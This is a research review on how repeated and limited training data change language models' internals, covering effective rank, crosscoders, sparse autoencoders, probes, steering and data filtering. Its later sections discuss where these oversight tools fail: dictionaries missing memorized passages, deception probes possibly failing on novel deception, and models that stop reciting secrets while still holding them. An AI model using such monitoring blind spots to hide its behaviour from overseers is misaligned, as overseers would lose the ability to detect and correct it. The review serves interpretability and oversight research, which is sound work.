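Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) give good reasons for doubt in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small models that varied in size, amount of data and training settings. For each model, they calculated the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

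The best models often had a high effective rank, but many models with a high effective rank performed poorly. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank varied from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Effective rank also did not predict how well a model could be fine-tuned or how much it would then forget.

Training settings had a clearer effect. Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised the rank, whether or not they improved the loss. This is a serious problem for any comparison that uses each model's best recipe, because a data-constrained model trained with very strong weight decay could have a higher effective rank than a compute-optimal one even if repetition had no effect on rank. Runs with more tokens also had a higher rank, but Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, so those runs also had larger batches.

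These results don't refute those of Li and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the rank of the activations varied much less than the rank of the matrix, and they warn against treating the two as interchangeable. Also, a measure that predicts performance poorly can still reveal an internal difference, as it did for the 28-million-parameter models, which had noticeably different matrices despite nearly equal losses.

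### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Effective rank can't identify which features a model has. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a more specific tool. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce separate dictionaries, with no reliable way to match their entries. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints:

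1. The researchers run the same text through each checkpoint and record its middle-layer activations.
2. The crosscoder combines these activations into a single list of active features.
3. It rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list, using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint.

The researchers then tested how much each feature helped a model choose the right verb form, as in "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". They estimated how much setting the feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. A feature's share at each checkpoint is the change there divided by the total across the checkpoints, so changes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would give shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. The table gives some of these shares for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters at three points in training.

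| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied on features tied to particular tokens early in training and on more general ones later. Its accuracy on this kind of grammar was already above 90% at 4 billion tokens and stayed stable after that, but the model used noticeably different features at 286 billion. In an OLMo model, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Checkpoints with equal scores on a task can therefore differ internally, although the later ones had presumably become better at predicting text in general.

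Researchers could train a crosscoder in the same way on a repeated-data model and a fresh-data model, and look for features that only one model uses. This would directly test for data-point features, but the text used to train the crosscoder would have to include the repeated passages, because otherwise a feature for a stored passage would never be active. A low share would mean only that a feature has little effect on the chosen task at that checkpoint, and the feature could still be present.

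Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single run so that differences in data or tokenization couldn't explain the changes. Two separately trained models would be harder to compare, because some features that seem to belong to only one of them might be due to their random starting points. This test therefore also needs a pair of models that differ only in their starting points.

### Long training is a different problem from repetition

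Pretraining a model for a very long time can make it perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored up to 3% lower than the earlier one on a test of instruction following and 2% lower on science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. The larger OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

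To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the trained weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, the gain from extra training outweighed this damage, but eventually the damage grew faster than the gain. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern.

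This experiment varied how long the models trained, not how often each passage was repeated, though extra epochs usually lengthen training too. Whether data-constrained models are also more fragile depends on which models they are compared with. If a model trained on repeated data and a model trained on fresh data process the same total number of tokens, they take the same number of steps, so long training should make them about equally fragile. But a model trained on repeated data could well be more fragile than one trained on the same text only once, because it trains for longer.

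The amounts of training also differ greatly. The decline in OLMo-1B began after 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues' largest data-constrained model trained on about one token per parameter, counting repeats. The risk is more relevant to small models trained for a long time on limited text.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the learning rate, which developers usually lower during training, rather than the number of tokens alone. In two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of training, sensitivity to noise was flat until the rate began to fall, then increased sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, fine-tuning also shifted the activations further from their original directions once the rate began to fall. These results measure internal change directly, but Rofin and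 colleagues acknowledge that they don't strictly prove its cause.

The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found that longer training made them more fragile. But longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so the way the rate falls may still matter. A study of repeated data must therefore use the same learning-rate schedule for both models, because otherwise a difference in fragility could come from the schedule.

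### Are models with equal loss alike inside?

One could reasonably expect data-constrained and compute-optimal models to be similar inside. Text has the same grammar and facts however often a model reads it, and any network has to represent them somehow to predict it well. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) gives this some support. It examined 1,314 checkpoints of models with three different architectures and found that their predictions went through similar phases, following short word patterns first and longer ones later. But these are similarities in behaviour, and networks that are quite different inside could produce them.

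The opposite view has better evidence. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) concluded from experiments on simplified datasets that pretraining loss doesn't fully determine how well a model does on later tasks. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) showed a clear difference in language models by comparing a standard optimizer with one that favors solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. In 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on the pretraining text by about 0.5 with the standard optimizer, but by only 0.1 with the other. The advantage remained when they compared checkpoints with the same pretraining loss. Applying the method briefly to a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens reduced forgetting by 31%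 after fine-tuning on maths.

The two optimizers therefore produced networks that predicted text equally well but responded very differently to further training. The experiment doesn't show whether the networks also had different features.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) directly measured representations in pairs of small networks. The networks in each pair had different training histories, then received the same 50,000 updates. Their average final accuracies were 98.5% and 98.3%, but their representations remained measurably different, with no sign that the gap was closing. Probes trained on many labelled examples performed about equally well on both networks, but differences were easier to see when the probes were trained on few examples.

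If language models behave similarly, whether data-constrained models differ inside from compute-optimal ones could depend on the tool used to compare them. A repeated-data model and a fresh-data model might differ in the geometry of their representations, even if a well-trained probe can detect the same concepts in both.

The amount of repetition surely matters too. The first few epochs raise loss only slightly compared with fresh data, and the paired Pythia models behave much alike, so internal differences after so little repetition are probably small on average. They could still be large for a few heavily duplicated passages or for rare concepts, which an average would hide. After dozens of epochs with an ordinary training recipe, the models no longer have equal loss, and it would be surprising if they were alike inside. Nobody has measured whether the repeated model has lost general features,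 kept them and also stored passages, or represents much the same features in a less orderly way.

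## What do these changes mean for interpretability tools and human oversight?

Heavy repetition of training data could leave a model with memorized passages that common interpretability tools miss, and it can make recall look like ability in tests. Moderate repetition probably matters much less. The tools also have weaknesses unrelated to repeated data, and researchers have measured these far better than any effect of repetition.

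The measurements come from ordinary language models, fine-tuned models and image generators, so their implications for data-constrained models are inferred.

### Why a dictionary would miss stored passages

A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of dictionary entries, and training puts each one where it most reduces the average error in reconstructing activations. An entry active on many tokens reduces that error far more than one active on a single passage. If a data-constrained model gives memorized passages their own directions, the dictionary will probably omit most of those directions.

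Suppose a model trains for 12 epochs on 4 billion unique tokens, or 80 million passages of 50 tokens, and stores 1% of the passages, each as its own direction. That makes 800,000 directions, about six times the number of entries in a large dictionary of 131,000. If researchers train the dictionary on 500 million tokens from the same corpus, about seven in eight of the stored passages won't appear in that sample. The direction for each passage that does appear will be active on about 50 tokens, while a general feature present on one token in 10,000 will be active on 50,000.

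The autoencoder would then approximate a stored passage using ordinary features, and the remainder would count as error. A researcher would see familiar features and no sign that the model had memorized the passage. This is an inference from how sparse autoencoders train, not a measurement.

### Dictionaries already differ from run to run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting point. An autoencoder uses one direction to detect each feature and another to rebuild it. The researchers counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

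Only 42% of entries were shared in a dictionary of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M, and 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of entries appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single dictionary evidently misses real patterns.

The entries that were active least often were the least likely to reappear, which fits the concern about stored passages. But many unshared entries were active more often than the shared ones. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less with each other, so adding entries to catch stored passages could make the results harder to reproduce.

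The amount of text used to train the autoencoder matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of entries that passed the same strict test on Gemma-2-2B for two autoencoder designs.

| Tokens for the autoencoder | BatchTopK design | ReLU design |
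|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Dictionaries trained on less text reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference dictionary, even though many of their features differed from the reference's. A good reconstruction score therefore helps little in deciding whether to trust an individual feature. In one loosely matched pair, the feature from a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical words, while the reference dictionary's feature responded to mathematical expressions and code.

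The language model was the same in every row, so this is a shortage of data for the tool, which researchers can fix by running more text through the model. If the model itself had too little training text, that could change which features exist, and training the autoencoder on more text wouldn't restore missing features. A dictionary trained for a data-constrained model and one trained for a compute-optimal model might differ in most entries, but two dictionaries for the same model could differ just as much.

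Biderman and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even for networks with random weights, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may not reflect anything the network learned.

These problems matter less for broad concepts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) labeled medical text using 600 medical entries from an existing Gemma 2 9B dictionary. They started from tokens that strongly activated at least two of these entries, so they relied less on any single entry. This safeguard isn't available for a stored passage that has only one entry or none.

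### Can a probe recognize memorized text?

Probes are attractive for oversight because they reuse activations the model already computes, so they add little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research that uses them as live monitors for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent.

A probe works on new cases only if the model processes them in a similar way to the cases the probe was trained on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a model that is just a huge lookup table of stored responses, which might have no consistent mechanism for deception that a probe could find. A real data-constrained model would be far from a pure lookup table, but if it had memorized some deceptive dialogues, a probe trained on its recitations might fail when the model deceived someone in a new way. Nobody appears to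 have tested this.

Memorization can be easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues identified memorized images in diffusion models from a few unusually strong activations. They suggest that language models might behave similarly, but they didn't test any.

Rupa and Andy (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. They took passages that a language model had memorized, such as the opening of a software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each. A probe could tell a single pair apart by its words, so they trained the probe on all but one pair and tested it on the one left out. From its accuracy, they subtracted the accuracy of a probe that separated two paraphrases, neither of them memorized. Averaged over layers, the difference was 35 percentage points in Pythia-70M, 19 in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral-7B.

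This suggests that memorized passages have something in common inside a model. However, part of the signal may only reflect the difference between original and altered text. An untrained copy of Pythia-70M, which can't have memorized anything, showed an advantage of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model on seven passages. Training did add something, because the trained model's advantage peaked in the fourth of its six layers, while the untrained model's peaked in the first and was gone by the last. The main tests also used few passages, mostly licences and standard website text.

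The direction a probe uses to recognize memorized text does not necessarily control whether the model recites it. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, the probe's advantage at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model kept reciting. Its average log-probability for the memorized tokens fell by at most 0.116 nats, so a typical token kept at least about 89% of its probability.

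A model can also stop reciting memorized text that a probe can still detect. The researchers trained a small model that had memorized several secrets to imitate one that had never seen them. It almost completely stopped producing the secrets, but a probe could still identify them with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% in the model it was imitating.

Auditors could misread a probe test for memorized text. After the researchers edited Pythia-70M with their own method, a new probe on its last layer misclassified every test passage. Reversing the probe's answers makes it 100% accurate, so its 0% accuracy doesn't prove that the memorized text is gone. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the accuracy or the error rate, whichever is higher. That figure also needs to be compared with results from shuffled labels, because with so few passages, the best of five layers reached about 93% in the top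 5% of shuffled trials.

### Heavily repeated text resists steering

In diffusion models, Zhang and colleagues found that memorized images were also hard to steer precisely. They added the average activation for a chosen style to the model's activations at increasing strengths. New images changed smoothly, while memorized ones changed abruptly at some threshold. They showed this with examples but did not measure it across many images.

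Nobody appears to have shown the same abrupt response in language models, but in a related experiment, text repeated more often was harder to suppress. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare a model with a reference model that has seen the same passages less often. They use the difference to find one direction that detects likely recitation and another that suppresses it, and they apply the second only when the first is strongly active.

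One experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for six epochs on 1,000 maths problems mixed with 100 invented personal records. One version of the data contained three copies of each record and another contained eight, so the model read each record 18 or 48 times.

| Copies of each record | Records recited in full: before and after steering | New maths problems solved: before and after steering |
|---|---|---|
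| 3 | 77% → 1% | 61% → 22% |
| 8 | 100% → 84% | 60% → 47% |

Steering almost eliminated recitation of the less repeated records, but it also removed most of the model's maths ability. It did not stop recitation of most of the heavily repeated records. The researchers used the same nominal steering strength in both cases but found the directions separately for each model, so the comparison is only approximate.

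Steering a model away from reciting its maths training answers reduced recitation from 88% to 83%, then 51%, then 25% as the steering strength increased. This average could appear to fall gradually even if the model stopped reciting each answer abruptly, at a different strength for each.

*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) takes its steering directions from the entries of a sparse autoencoder. If those entries change from one run to the next, the effect of steering could change too.

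### Does filtering harmful text make harm harder to detect?

Developers often remove harmful text before training, which deliberately makes data on that subject scarce. A model that has seen little harmful text might represent it poorly. Filtering could therefore make harmful output rarer but leave overseers less able to detect or suppress the harmful output that remains.

Li and colleagues provide evidence for this concern, since their models were easier to steer away from toxicity after training on some toxic forum posts. Of the 50 tokens closest to the direction of a toxicity probe, about 11 were toxic in the model trained with forum posts, compared with about 6 in the model trained without them.

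*Deep Ignorance* (2025) finds that the effect of filtering training data depends on what developers remove. Models trained without text related to biological threats lacked that knowledge, and it was hard to restore. But in earlier experiments the paper discusses, models trained without toxic or generally harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered models.

Rathi and Radford's experiments give stronger evidence against a general dilemma. They removed medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of compute-optimal models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others they removed only the medical tokens, replacing them with a special marker. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than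 1/7,000 as much computation.

Probes on the filtered models could still tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The researchers then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions. The model filtered by removing tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

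Rathi and Radford offer a plausible explanation for the conflict with the toxicity results. A model can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words, but toxic text often uses familiar words in a harmful way, so unfamiliarity is a poor guide to toxicity. This explanation is consistent with the finding that probes on the filtered models did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. After filtering, an overseer may therefore still be able to tell that a request concerns a forbidden subject, but be less able to tell which part of the subject it concerns.

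Filtering also reduces the supply of unique text, which could lead a developer to train for more epochs. Removing only the harmful tokens, instead of whole documents, reduces this loss because it keeps the harmless text around them. None of these filtering experiments tested whether their results hold after many epochs.

### When recall looks like ability

A test measures ability only if the model hasn't stored the answers. In three training runs, Zhang, Shang and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, and the resulting models reproduced the first 30 tokens of 84% to 88% of their training answers but solved only 59% to 60% of new problems.

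These results show that a model can recall some answers almost perfectly while having moderate ability on new problems. They aren't an estimate of how much accidental leaks distort published scores, because the percentages measure different things and the researchers trained on the problems deliberately. Suppose a model can solve 59% of a test's questions without having seen them. If a fifth of the questions had leaked and the model answered all of those correctly, it would score about 67%.

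Repeating data can make the leak of test questions into training data worse. If a leaked question is in a source that the developer repeats ten times, the model trains on it ten times. The leak may still be hard to detect from the model alone. Wei and colleagues found that loss was only a weak clue after four copies of a test question.

Suppressing recall doesn't reveal a model's true ability either. In one run, the strongest steering cut recitation of training answers from 88% to 25%, but accuracy on new problems also fell, from 59% to 46%. Questions written after the developer collected the training data are a safer test.

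### Reasons for optimism

Memorized text could be easier for overseers to handle than general behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive, because they can compare a recited passage with the original. Researchers have also suppressed most recitation in one model by removing low-curvature weights, without listing the passages they wanted to remove.

General abilities seem harder to remove than memorized passages. Rathi and Radford compared filtering medical tokens out of the training data with an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of medical text. When they trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models further, the filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned one to recover its performance on medical text. No experiment appears to have compared removing memorized passages with removing general abilities in the same model, so the difference in difficulty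 is still an inference.

Memorized text may also be fairly easy to locate. In the 12 combinations of model and dataset that Zhang, Shang and Li examined, a tenth of the tokens accounted for 30% to 89% of the total log-probability gained on tokens that the model predicted better than a reference model did. But the method needs a suitable reference. As the reference model saw more of the same passages, the chance of ranking a memorized passage above one that wasn't memorized fell from 92% to 49%, no better than guessing. For a model trained for many epochs, an overseer would therefore want the reference to be a checkpoint from before the repeats or a model trained on different text.

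Moderate repetition, up to about four epochs, should cause fewer problems in the first place, though overseers should still check passages with many copies.

### What to ask a developer

Total training tokens reveal little about repetition. An overseer could learn more by asking for:

- the number of unique tokens in each source and how many times the model read them, because a low average can hide text that the model read many times
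- the number of exact and near copies left after deduplication, and any extra weight given to widely copied documents
- the weight decay and learning-rate schedule, which can change a model's internals without any change in repetition
- checkpoints from before the first repeat, from the end of each epoch and from the end of training
- the rules for filtering harmful text and the results of any search for test questions, including reworded ones

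Some open developers already publish much of this. The Olmo 3 and K2-V2 reports explain how their developers chose repeat rates, and the Pythia and Hubble teams released checkpoints.

Closed developers generally disclose less. For instance, the loss figures OpenAI has published for its models don't include repeat rates. A company that considers its data a trade secret could still give an auditor a table of repeat rates without handing over the text.

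### Repairing models or studying how they form

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on repairing finished models and should study how training produces their behaviour. They set out three goals, each harder than the last: predicting a property before training ends, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the desired properties.

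Memorization is one of the more promising targets for prediction. The Pythia researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text seen later in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods supported the prediction. A large model's partly trained checkpoints are also more useful than smaller, fully trained models for predicting which passages it will memorize. Neither approach can yet reliably identify these passages in advance.

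Developers releasing models now can't wait for a theory of training, and Biderman and colleagues accept that repairs are often necessary. They want research on training to supplement those repairs. Their case is especially strong for repeated data, because developers choose the number of epochs before training, and suppressing memorized text afterwards often damages other abilities. So far, however, researchers have mainly been able to predict loss. They have no equivalent formula for how many epochs will produce data-point features or weaken a probe, and outside researchers can't look for one if they receive only the finished weights.
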